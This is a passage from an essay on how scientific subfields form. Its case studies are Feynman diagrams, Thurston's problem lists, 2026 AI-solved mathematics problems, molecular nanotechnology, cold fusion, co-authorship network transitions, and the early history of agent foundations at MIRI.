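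At the beginning nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1. Leaving out recruitment and repeated contact, the two middle equations become dE/dt = βI − κE and dI/dt = κE − γI. Suppose E and I both grow at a steady rate r. Then (r + κ)E = βI and (r + γ)I = κE, and multiplying these together gives

(r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ.

If β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2 a year, researchers stay active for five years and R0 is 3. With a two-year apprenticeship, κ is 0.5 and r is about 0.22 a year, so the number of active researchers doubles every 3.2 years. With a six-month apprenticeship, κ is 2, r is about 0.32, and the doubling time falls to 2.2 years. Over ten years of steady growth, the field grows to about 24 times its starting size with the six-month apprenticeship, compared with 9 times with the two-year one. β would have to be about 40 percent higher for the two-year apprenticeship to produce the same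 growth rate.

Shortening the apprenticeship leaves R0 at 3 if no learners drop out, because each researcher recruits the same number of people, only sooner. If some drop out each year, a shorter apprenticeship also raises R0, because more of them finish. A course or a good set of worked examples can therefore make a subfield grow faster even if it does not make the subject more attractive.

### What the fits found

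Bettencourt and colleagues tried three related models of how the diagrams spread. The simplest had no apprenticeship, the second added one, and the third also included repeated contact and a group of sceptics who compete for the same newcomers. The table gives R0 from each model's best fit.

| Country | No apprenticeship | With apprenticeship | With apprenticeship, sceptics and repeated contact |
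|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 38 | 18 |
| Japan | 50 | 150 | 75 |
| Soviet Union | 6 | 53 | 19 |

Japan comes first in all three models, which agrees with the history. The values are much less trustworthy, because they change at least threefold between models. The models also fit the data for Japan and the Soviet Union almost equally well, so those data give little reason to prefer one model.

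R0 is large mainly because the models estimate an active period of decades, although the data cover only six years in the United States and Japan and eight in the Soviet Union. The researchers capped the period at 40 years, and both American fits with apprenticeship reached that cap. A lower cap would have given a lower R0. The apprenticeship times in the second model are also doubtful. They are almost four years for the United States but only five months for Japan and seven for the Soviet Union, although most authors in those two countries were students with several years of training. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to the lack of repeated contact in the model.

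In 2008 they fitted the four equations to the number of authors in six other fields. Two are theories about the early universe: inflation (a period of extremely rapid expansion) and cosmic strings (thin defects that might have been left over from that time). The others are prions (misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as scrapie in sheep), the H5N1 bird flu virus, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing.

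| Field | β (per year) | Apprenticeship (years) | Active period (years) | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The fitted curves follow the data closely in every field, and some estimates make sense. The two purely theoretical fields have the highest contact rates, perhaps because it is easier to pick up a pencil-and-paper method than to build a laboratory. Other estimates are odd. Inflation and cosmic strings were rival theories that attracted similar researchers, and about 15 percent of their authors published on both, yet their R0 values differ by a factor of 25. The estimates for repeated contact are close to zero in most fields,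 although repeated contact is common in the histories of Feynman diagrams.

The number of authors working on inflation rose in nearly a straight line for more than 20 years. Crane had associated this pattern with areas that lack personal ties, but inflation has the highest fitted contact rate of the six fields. In the model, ideas pass so quickly that the field grows only as fast as newcomers arrive. An earlier report on the same work, *Population Modeling of the Emergence and Development of Scientific Fields* (Bettencourt, Castillo-Chávez and colleagues, 2006), found that doubling the contact rate hardly changed the curve, so an R0 of 128 would fit about as well as 64.

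### Fitting an elephant

A model with this many adjustable parameters can fit growth that has nothing to do with contagion. Slides for a talk on *The power of a good idea*, by Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, quote John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. The most complicated model of the diagrams' spread has twelve, including the initial size of each group. In the best fit to the American data, four of the twelve are within about 1 percent of limits the researchers set beforehand, so those limits probably influenced the result as much as the data did. For the Soviet Union, the extra parameters did not improve the fit. Six years of data could not rule out solutions in which the sceptics eventually win, so the researchers had to exclude those solutions themselves.

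If a funding agency raises a field's budget by 24 percent a year, the field doubles every 3.2 years, as in the example with the two-year apprenticeship, even if every new researcher learns from a textbook rather than from another researcher. Something similar happened in physics after the war, when American graduate enrolment doubled about every six years and the federal government spent more than ten times as much on physics as before. For quantum computing, Bettencourt and colleagues had to make recruitment start in 1990 for their model to fit the data, and they say that other forms of the model might fit as well.

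They acknowledge that better data on training and recruitment would help show whether a field grew because new people arrived or because contact converted people who were already there. The model also assumes that any researcher is equally likely to meet any other, which was plainly untrue when most of the teaching went through one institute in Princeton. Some of the same researchers later studied how co-authorship networks join up, using data on who worked with whom. Kaiser's reconstruction of who taught whom is still the best evidence that personal contact mattered for Feynman diagrams. The model is more useful for working out what would follow if contact did drive growth, such as how much time a subfield would gain by training people faster.

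## Thurston's two fields: informal notes and problem lists in mathematics

Physicists learned Feynman's diagrams largely because Dyson and the Princeton postdocs made an effort to teach them. The American mathematician William Thurston (1946–2012) shaped two fields but made a similar effort only in the second. He compared them in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. In the theory of foliations, he proved strong theorems quickly but explained little of the background, and people left the field. In the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he mailed out lecture notes, trained students and published a list of questions, and the field grew.

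### Foliations

A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a book. On the surface of a doughnut, for example, the layers can be closed circles or curves that wind around forever without closing up. Mathematicians want to know which spaces have foliations and how to tell one foliation from another.

Thurston started working on foliations as a graduate student. In *Foliations*, a talk on Thurston's legacy, Ghys counts about a dozen papers that Thurston published on the subject between 1972 and 1976. One theorem from 1973 gives an idea of their strength. If there is a tiny flat tile at every point of a three-dimensional space, with the tilt changing smoothly from point to point, the tiles usually do not join up into layers. Thurston proved that one can always tilt them gradually until they do.

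Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of foliations because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and he soon turned to other topics too.

Thurston thought the field still had good questions, and he blamed its decline on two other things. First, his papers were in the usual formidable style and assumed background that few people in a young field shared, so newcomers struggled to learn the key proofs. Second, he had supposed that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed what he called "theorem-credits", the recognition for proving theorems on which mathematical careers depend. A student who expected Thurston to prove everything first had little reason to start working in the field.

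### Three-manifolds and the mailing list

A three-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space close up but may be connected differently on a large scale. In one example, a traveller who leaves a room through the ceiling comes back up through the floor, and opposite walls work the same way. Thurston's geometrization conjecture is that every finite three-manifold can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries. It includes the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question from 1904 about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere.

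The most important of the eight is hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. At the time, most topologists considered it an obscure side branch. Two or three years after proposing the conjecture, Thurston proved it for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds, but hardly anyone had the background to follow him.

Thurston began writing notes for a graduate course and gave copies to a few people. Others wrote to ask for them, and eventually he was sending instalments to about 1,200 people every couple of months. Many groups ran seminars on the notes. They typically told him that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, but the seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

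At a summer workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. The reverse was true of other parts, and nobody there could have followed some parts within an hour. He decided to concentrate on the concepts and to be slow in publishing proofs of everything he knew how to prove. This left other people room to find their own proofs and get credit for them.

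### The 24 questions

In 1982 Thurston ended a survey paper with 24 questions and projects. They ranged from the geometrization conjecture itself to jobs for a programmer.

| Question, simplified | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. Do all three-manifolds split into geometric pieces? | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2003 |
| 18. Does every hyperbolic three-manifold unwrap, in finitely many layers, into a ring of stacked surfaces? | Ian Agol proved it in 2012 |
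| 21. Write a program to calculate hyperbolic structures | SnapPea and other software, 1990s and 2000s |
| 22. Tabulate the volumes of many three-manifolds and get a practical feel for them | The same software |
| 23. Show that the ratio of two volumes is not always a fraction | Still open in 2012 |

Thurston gave advice with some of the questions. He expected that answers to questions 6, 7 and 8 would together prove 5, and he saw little prospect of answering 16 without first knowing that the manifold was hyperbolic, which is part of question 1. Perelman answered question 1, but not with the approach Thurston had suggested. He used an equation that smooths out a space's curvature much as heat evens out in a metal bar. Agol answered 16 nine years after Perelman's proof. Because the list specified results and left the method open, it probably carried less risk of locking the field into one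 approach too early than a shared technique does.

Thurston hoped for a solid understanding of the subject by 2000. By then mathematicians had settled only about a quarter of the 24 questions on his list, even counting the software, but by 2012 they had settled 22. Several of his former doctoral students, including Danny Calegari, Richard Canary, David Gabai and Yair Minsky, helped answer them. Scientific American's *Getting into Shapes* gives a different count, reporting that a proof announced in March 2012 resolved the last of 23 questions.

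The dates also depend on what counts as settled. When the 1982 paper went to press, Thurston added a note saying that question 2 and most of question 3 were proven. Michel Boileau heard him lecture on this work in 1984. In *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Boileau recalls that he understood the ideas only thirteen years later, when he began writing a complete proof with Joan Porti and Bernhard Leeb. They published it in 2005.

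### Other explanations for the difference

Ghys's slides give mixed evidence on whether only hard problems were left in foliations. They list significant theorems from 1982 and 1999, so there was still work for the people who stayed. But they also describe a "main open problem", about a number Thurston studied in 1971, that was still unsolved decades later. A student in 1975 could not easily have told which problems were within reach.

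Three-manifolds may also have been a more attractive subject than foliations. The Poincaré conjecture was already famous, and Agol's *Future Directions in 3-Manifold Geometry and Topology* lists knot theory, four-dimensional spaces and parts of group theory among the fields closely linked to three-manifolds. Foliations were fashionable when Thurston arrived, and he thought mathematicians tended to follow fads. Some of the mathematicians working on foliations would probably have left whatever he did.

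The chance to earn credit seems a better explanation than the difficulty of Thurston's writing. People who struggled through his notes on the second field could publish what they worked out, as Boileau and his colleagues did. Difficulty cannot explain much by itself, because the second field was hard to enter too. Few people worked through the deeper sections of the notes until much later, and Thurston's papers on the Haken proof drew almost no response.

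Holding back proofs can also go wrong. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that Thurston had given "beautiful but insufficient hints" and never fully published his proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that readers often forget that his essay was a reply to them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes how, after leaving academia to found a machine-learning company, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He hoped that someone younger would write it up, but now thinks that by claiming the result he removed the incentive for anyone else to do so. Thurston probably avoided this problem because he also taught people enough to find different proofs, which were worth publishing.

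Most of the evidence is Thurston's memory of his own career. *As Thurston Says* criticises educational writers for drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, and uses the reception of Thurston's essay as an example. A yearly count of new authors in each field, and of how many of them Thurston had taught, would be more convincing. His explanation is plausible, but he changed his writing, publishing habits and subject all at once, so the effects of each change are hard to separate.

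### What makes a problem list useful

An open problem list is a published set of questions that newcomers can take up without the author's supervision. AI safety researchers have written several for agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability. Thurston's list worked well partly because students could start on the software or the tables before mastering the hardest proofs. Others could then use the results to test their guesses.

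Newcomers also need some idea of how hard each problem is. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) offered cash for solutions to some of the problems he posed, with larger sums for those he thought harder. Most had no prize, which has caused confusion about their difficulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that Thomas Bloom's website catalogues about 1,000 Erdős problems. About 380 had solutions by September 2025, and people and AI systems solved roughly 50 more in early 2026. Several of these were no harder than challenging homework. Bloom noticed that some mathematicians then became dismissive of Erdős problems in general, so he compiled a list of the ten best. A prize does not guarantee attention. Scientific American reports that for years nobody collected the $2,000 Michel Talagrand offered for solving a pair of problems.

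It should also be clear when someone has solved a problem. David Hilbert presented ten problems in Paris in 1900 and later published a list of 23. His tenth was to find a procedure that decides whether any given equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions, and in 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no such procedure exists. His sixth was to give physics a mathematical foundation, and people still disagree about what would count as finishing it. Thurston's question 19, the other one still open in 2012, has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify which "topological and geometric properties" of a family of manifolds to find. Hilbert's list also covered most of mathematics, so it gave many existing fields a goal but did not create a new one.

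The main argument against lists is that they reward the person who finishes a problem more than the people who made it solvable. Bessis became well known for settling a classical conjecture, but he thinks his real achievement was two definitions in an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. Someone writing a list cannot easily ask for a good definition that nobody has thought of yet. A list also directs people towards what its author finds interesting. Thurston thought that mathematicians would prove more theorems if they spread out more evenly, though he admitted that most do not like to be lonely.

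### When AI solves the list

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from most areas of mathematics, all from one unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was part of Hilbert's eighth problem.

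In some fields, most of the listed problems were solved in one day. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short responses in the days after the October release. Xiaolei Wu found that the section on group theory included almost all the field's major open problems, although at least the Whitehead conjecture remained open. Henry Wilton argued that open problems are a resource mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries, and that they give the community structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He accused OpenAI of washing these away for money.

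In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the example of a "whole subcommunity" that was trying to prove L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. OpenAI's model proved it. Aaronson still rejects the idea that companies should leave such problems alone. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that mathematicians who object have shown only that it hurts their careers. He also expects that once people understood the new ideas in the 372 papers, they could use them for many other things. Much of this is compatible with Wilton's claim that the community will suffer.

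The release looks a lot like Thurston's work on foliations, on a much larger scale. The results came quickly, the papers are hard to read, and the credit for proving the theorems is no longer available. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Aaronson quotes her as saying that the paper proving it was impossible to read without AI help and that its central construction was "alien craziness", but that there was a lot to learn from it.

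People who left foliations could move to a neighbouring subject, but the 2026 results cover most of mathematics. Readers now also have help that Thurston's readers did not have. Moshkovitz asked Astra, an OpenAI model, for two basic properties of one part of the proof, and it put them together from claims scattered across the paper. AI may therefore make proofs easier to understand even as it removes the reward for finding them.

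There are already some signs of new work. In May, OpenAI's model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that this had inspired further research by August, though the company has an interest in saying so. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs. Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in two of the October solutions, which were to seemingly unrelated problems. He concluded that mathematicians should greatly expand their idea of what they do, rather than retreat to whatever machines still cannot do. Nicholas Williams pointed out that they also have to decide which conjectures are good.

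The outlook for students is more worrying. The number theorist Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley in September that they might be entering a profession that would not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the audience as angry. Henry Bradford worries most that bright young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the craft. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. These should help students learn the new proofs, but universities will still have to decide how much credit to give someone who spends a doctorate explaining one.

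## Two fields that did not take hold: molecular nanotechnology and cold fusion

Molecular nanotechnology and cold fusion both had informal writing and an enthusiastic network, but neither took hold. They help test whether those two things are enough to found a subfield, which we can't learn from phage research, Feynman diagrams and three-manifolds because all three grew. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects with machines that put molecules exactly where the designer wants them. Cold fusion is the supposed release of nuclear energy in a tabletop experiment near room temperature.

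### Drexler's books and institute

The engineer K. Eric Drexler published the basic idea of molecular nanotechnology in a scientific journal in 1981 and brought it to a wide audience in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*. The book is about assemblers, tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond in the right place. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution, let people live far longer and open up the solar system. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves would threaten life on Earth.

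Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare for molecular nanotechnology. He took a doctorate in the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1991 and turned his thesis into *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on the physics of desktop factories. Ralph Merkle and a few others studied some of the proposed reactions with computer models. The network therefore had a programme statement, which Mullins thought successful groups tend to write. But nobody had built even a simple assembler, so the network lacked the research success that Mullins thought it needed before it could grow into a cluster.

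The popular book drew people into nanotechnology, though not always to Drexler's agenda. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a family of hollow carbon molecules, read it in 1991 and later wrote that it had started him in nanotechnology. He used the word to mean chemistry and materials science at very small scales, without assemblers.

### A government programme that took the name

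The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Most of the work it funded was Smalley's kind, and Drexler began to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. In late 2003 Congress passed a law that increased the funding, and annual spending was due to exceed $1 billion in 2008.

An earlier version of the bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, for a timeline and research agenda. The final version limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists could already carry out, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. According to the magazine The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted to a reporter that the Alliance had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed.

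The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, argued that politicians believed in his vision and thought they were funding it. One congressman had spoken of moving to "an age of self-replication". It is unclear from a few speeches how many votes the vision won, but it probably made the subject sound more exciting than the few products then on sale, such as stain-resistant trousers. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats whose research counts as nanotechnology as a political question, with consequences for funding and legislation. Drexler lost that contest, and although students had plenty of places to work on "nanotechnology" after 2000, hardly any of those places worked on assemblers.

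### The argument with Smalley

Smalley had argued in 2001 that two problems made assemblers impossible. The first, which he called "fat fingers," was that controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms in a tiny space, and the fingers doing this would themselves be made of atoms, so too few would fit. The second, "sticky fingers," was that an atom would tend to stick to the finger carrying it.

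In a 2003 open letter, which Baum reprints with the rest of the exchange, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that assemblers would position whole molecules, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) already work without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials that modern technology needs. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

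Smalley made his best point in his last letter, where he argued that two molecules pushed together by a robot arm will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list". Experiments could have settled this disagreement one reaction at a time. Drexler had detailed calculations but no working example. Smalley knew from his experience as a chemist how reactions go wrong, which is a good reason to expect difficulty but does not prove that assemblers are impossible.

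Drexler also wrote that molecular manufacturing needed a planned engineering effort, and that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve it. If he was right, the field was hard to join. A phage student could get a result in a day or two, and Thurston's readers could start by tabulating volumes, but a chemistry student in the 1990s could not build one part of a nanofactory and see whether it worked. A design on paper did little to persuade other chemists.

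### The parallel with cryonics

Muehlhauser (2017) compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to learn how to grow research on the risks of advanced AI. Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. They preserved only about 250 people between the 1960s and 2017.

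Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics courted the public before they had done much technical work, and that they disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, chemists and cryobiologists respectively. Those scientists resented the attention the advocates got, and some wrongly suspected that the advocates had also received a lot of money. They then excluded the advocates. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral regulator to investigate.

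This may have made little difference. Muehlhauser says that doubts about whether the technologies can work might entirely explain the slow growth, and that he is very uncertain about the rest. His diagnosis also fits nanotechnology less well than cryonics, because Drexler's journal paper came five years before his popular book, and that book first interested Smalley. Muehlhauser looked at both cases fairly quickly. For example, he mistakenly dates the National Nanotechnology Initiative to 2003, the year of the later law.

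### The obvious methods often work

People have tried most of the obvious ways to build a research field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, and Muehlhauser's broader conclusion was that they often work.

Bioethics is the only case he studied fairly thoroughly. Its funders spent perhaps $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. 84 percent of schools required one by 1984.

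The philanthropic money arrived when courts and government commissions needed experts from outside the American Medical Association, which mostly left the questions raised by new treatments and research scandals to each doctor's conscience. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy but says this is hard to know.

Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is a more impressionistic case. Henry Manne, a tireless organiser and fundraiser, ran seminars for judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of US federal judges had attended one. Newcomers also had plenty of easy work to do. One scholar remembered having an idea and getting the article accepted by a major law review four days later.

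Muehlhauser chose cases partly because good sources existed, so his phrase "often work" may be too optimistic for new fields in general. Also, neither bioethics nor law and economics depended on a physical effect that might not exist.

### Cold fusion after 1989

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion in a glass cell. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

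Many physicists doubted this at once. In the known reactions, deuterium fusion that produces one watt of heat also releases about a trillion neutrons a second, a dangerous dose for anyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons had reported far fewer. Teams at Caltech, MIT and the Harwell laboratory in England tried the experiment and found neither the heat nor the neutrons. Other groups occasionally reported extra heat but could not produce it reliably. In November 1989 a panel of the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not convincing.

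Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, found that cold fusion publications rose from 246 in 1989 to 320 in 1990, then fell to 96 in 1992 and 20 in 2001. He compared cold fusion with polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Polywater research peaked at 132 publications in 1970, and the last five appeared in 1974.

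Cold fusion researchers, by contrast, carried on. They started a series of international conferences in 1990 and adopted new names for the subject, such as "low energy nuclear reactions". But they increasingly wrote for each other. In 1989, general science journals published 33 of the 179 papers in the main citation index, and journals of nuclear science and technology published 28. In 2001, the general journals published none of the 17 papers in the index, and the nuclear journals published 13. A loyal network can evidently keep a subject going for many years without a result that outsiders can reproduce.

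### Counting links between authors

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) looked for a sign in co-authorship that separates successful fields from failed ones. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, they traced seven successful fields and used cold fusion as the failed case. Two of them had earlier helped model the spread of ideas as a contagion.

Two authors have a link if they have written a paper together in the field. As a field grows, the total number of links is roughly E·N^α, where N is the number of authors so far and E and α are constants that differ between fields. Each link has two ends, so the average number of links per author is twice the total divided by N:

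average links per author = 2E·N^(α−1).

For quantum computing, E is 0.38 and α is 1.22. The average number of co-authors per author is therefore 0.76 × 100^0.22, or about 2.1, when the field has 100 authors, and about 3.5 when it has 1,000. Each doubling of the field raises the average by about 16 percent. If α is 1, N^(α−1) is always 1, so the average stays at 2E however many people join. *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008) estimates α for cold fusion at 0.99 ± 0.02. Newcomers brought their own co-authors, but the groups did not work together more as the field grew.

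### How a field joins up

In a young field, small teams publish separately. When someone moves to a new laboratory or works with a second team, two clusters become one. As links per author increase, these mergers can eventually join most of the field into one network. This network is called a giant connected component, a single cluster that contains a large share of all authors, any two of whom are joined by a chain of co-authors. Physicists call this kind of change percolation and use the same mathematics to describe how wet patches in a porous rock merge until water can run through it.

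The average has to be fairly high before this happens, because many links don't connect one team to another. Five people who write one paper together have four links each, but may have no connection to anyone else.

*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) examines the clusters outside the largest one. These clusters grow as teams merge, then shrink as the largest cluster absorbs them. The transition happens at about the time they peak. The table gives the number of authors at the transition and the average number of links per author, first as measured and then as calculated from the formula.

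| Field | α | Authors at the transition | Average links, measured | Average links, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 18 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 61 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 228 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
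| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Nanotechnology here means the mainstream field, which had 333,990 authors by 2010. The table omits cold fusion because it never formed a giant component, even though it had 1,637 authors. Most of the fields in the table had fewer when their giant components formed.

The largest cluster is still small at the transition. According to the fitted curve, it holds about 11 percent of authors in a field that reaches the transition at 171 people, and about 4 percent in one that reaches it at 1,460. At this stage, tight groups form a chain, with only a few people linking each to the next. The 2008 report suggests that postdocs provide many of these links because they move every few years, as the Princeton postdocs did with Feynman diagrams. It also notes that biomedical postdocs stay in one post about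 a third longer than physicists do, and that α is lower in the biomedical fields. Bettencourt and Kaiser call this explanation preliminary, which seems right given only two biomedical fields.

### Problems with the measure

The fits are noisy near the transition. Bettencourt and Kaiser say their formula tends to underestimate links when a network is small, but in the table it overestimates them for five of the nine fields, and by a factor of about two for influenza and prions. The results also depend on which papers the search finds. The 2008 report gives 25,464 authors for carbon nanotubes up to 2005, while the 2015 paper gives only 4,190 up to 2011.

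This matters a good deal for cold fusion, the only failed field in the comparison. The 2008 report found 871 publications from 1980 to 2005, while Ackermann found 1,309 in only thirteen of those years. Missing papers remove links from the network, so the field's failure to join up could be partly an effect of the database. Citron and Way (2018) found this kind of effect in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, which used software to sort 189,000 physics preprints into 50 topics. Twenty-two topics each formed a dense giant component, 17 formed a looser, tree-like one, and nine formed none. In a fuller database of published papers, ten more topics, mostly experimental, formed large components.

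Bettencourt and Kaiser count two people as permanently linked after one joint paper. Citron and Way also tried letting links expire after two or five years, and found that some giant components then formed much more slowly and others never formed.

A low α does not mean that a field is unsound. H5N1 influenza is a real virus, yet research on it has an α of 1.05 ± 0.03, not far from that of cold fusion. Nor does a giant component prove that a field has made a discovery. The 2008 report notes that very large collections, such as all US patents, can join up in a similar way without being a single field. Healthy fields can also stay partly divided. *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century* (2026), which covers a theory of how materials deform and crack, puts only about half of the authors in the largest component, although their number has tripled since 2019.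 In transportation research, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) found that the share in the largest component rose from 3.4 percent in 1975 to 67.4 percent in 2025.

Most importantly, the measure cannot show whether links cause success or result from it. A result that other laboratories can reproduce gives people a reason to collaborate. Most groups that tried cold fusion in 1989 found nothing and went back to their own work, so they had no reason to write a second paper with anyone. More workshops would probably have created more links between these groups without making their experiments produce more heat.

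### Has anyone tried it on AI safety?

Nobody seems to have estimated α for AI safety or dated a transition. *What holds AI safety together* is the closest attempt. PhD students in social science mapped 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that more than 95 percent of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single component.

That figure is probably too high for the field as a whole. The students hand-picked papers to represent what practitioners see as the canon, and well-known papers tend to have well-connected authors. Commenters on the post thought 200 papers was too few, and one estimated that adding the output of several training programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The map is also a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether links per author rose as the field grew.

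Roytburg and Miller used a much larger set of papers, but they were measuring the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the two communities. They lay on 53 percent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

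Estimating α for AI safety would require deciding how to treat papers from large companies. A paper with 50 authors adds 1,225 links, even if all 50 work in the same building. The PhD students dealt with this by giving each link less weight the more authors a paper had. Blog posts are a harder problem, because people who build on each other's posts for years may never write a paper together.

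## Agent foundations: a subfield built on essays and formal problems

Agent foundations is the oldest technical subfield of AI alignment, and much of its work has appeared in blog and forum posts. Its researchers hope to understand mathematically how a goal-directed reasoner behaves before anyone builds one smarter than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, led the work for about ten years and then parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024.

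### From a mailing list to a problem list

According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to speed up AI, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it then called "the Friendly AI problem". He and others argued about it on the SL4 mailing list and, from 2009, on the discussion site LessWrong. Until about 2012, the institute mainly tried to build a community of people interested in risks from AI and in better reasoning.

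Some of the first technical ideas in agent foundations were published as forum posts. In 2009, Wei Dai posted updateless decision theory, a rule for choosing well when others can predict the choice, on LessWrong. MIRI began inviting mathematicians to workshops that lasted about a week in 2012, and made research its main activity in 2013.

The programme statement came a year later. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compared their aim to the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can build that player, but its description tells programmers what a practical program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted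 a similar description for general intelligence. They chose problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI system. Among them were:

- Naturalised induction: how should an agent learn about a world that it is itself part of?
- Logical counterfactuals: what would happen if a program did something that, given its code, it will not do?
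- Logical uncertainty: how should an agent assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not worked out?
- Vingean reflection: how can an agent trust a smarter successor whose choices it cannot predict?
- Corrigibility: what kind of reasoning would lead an agent to accept correction?

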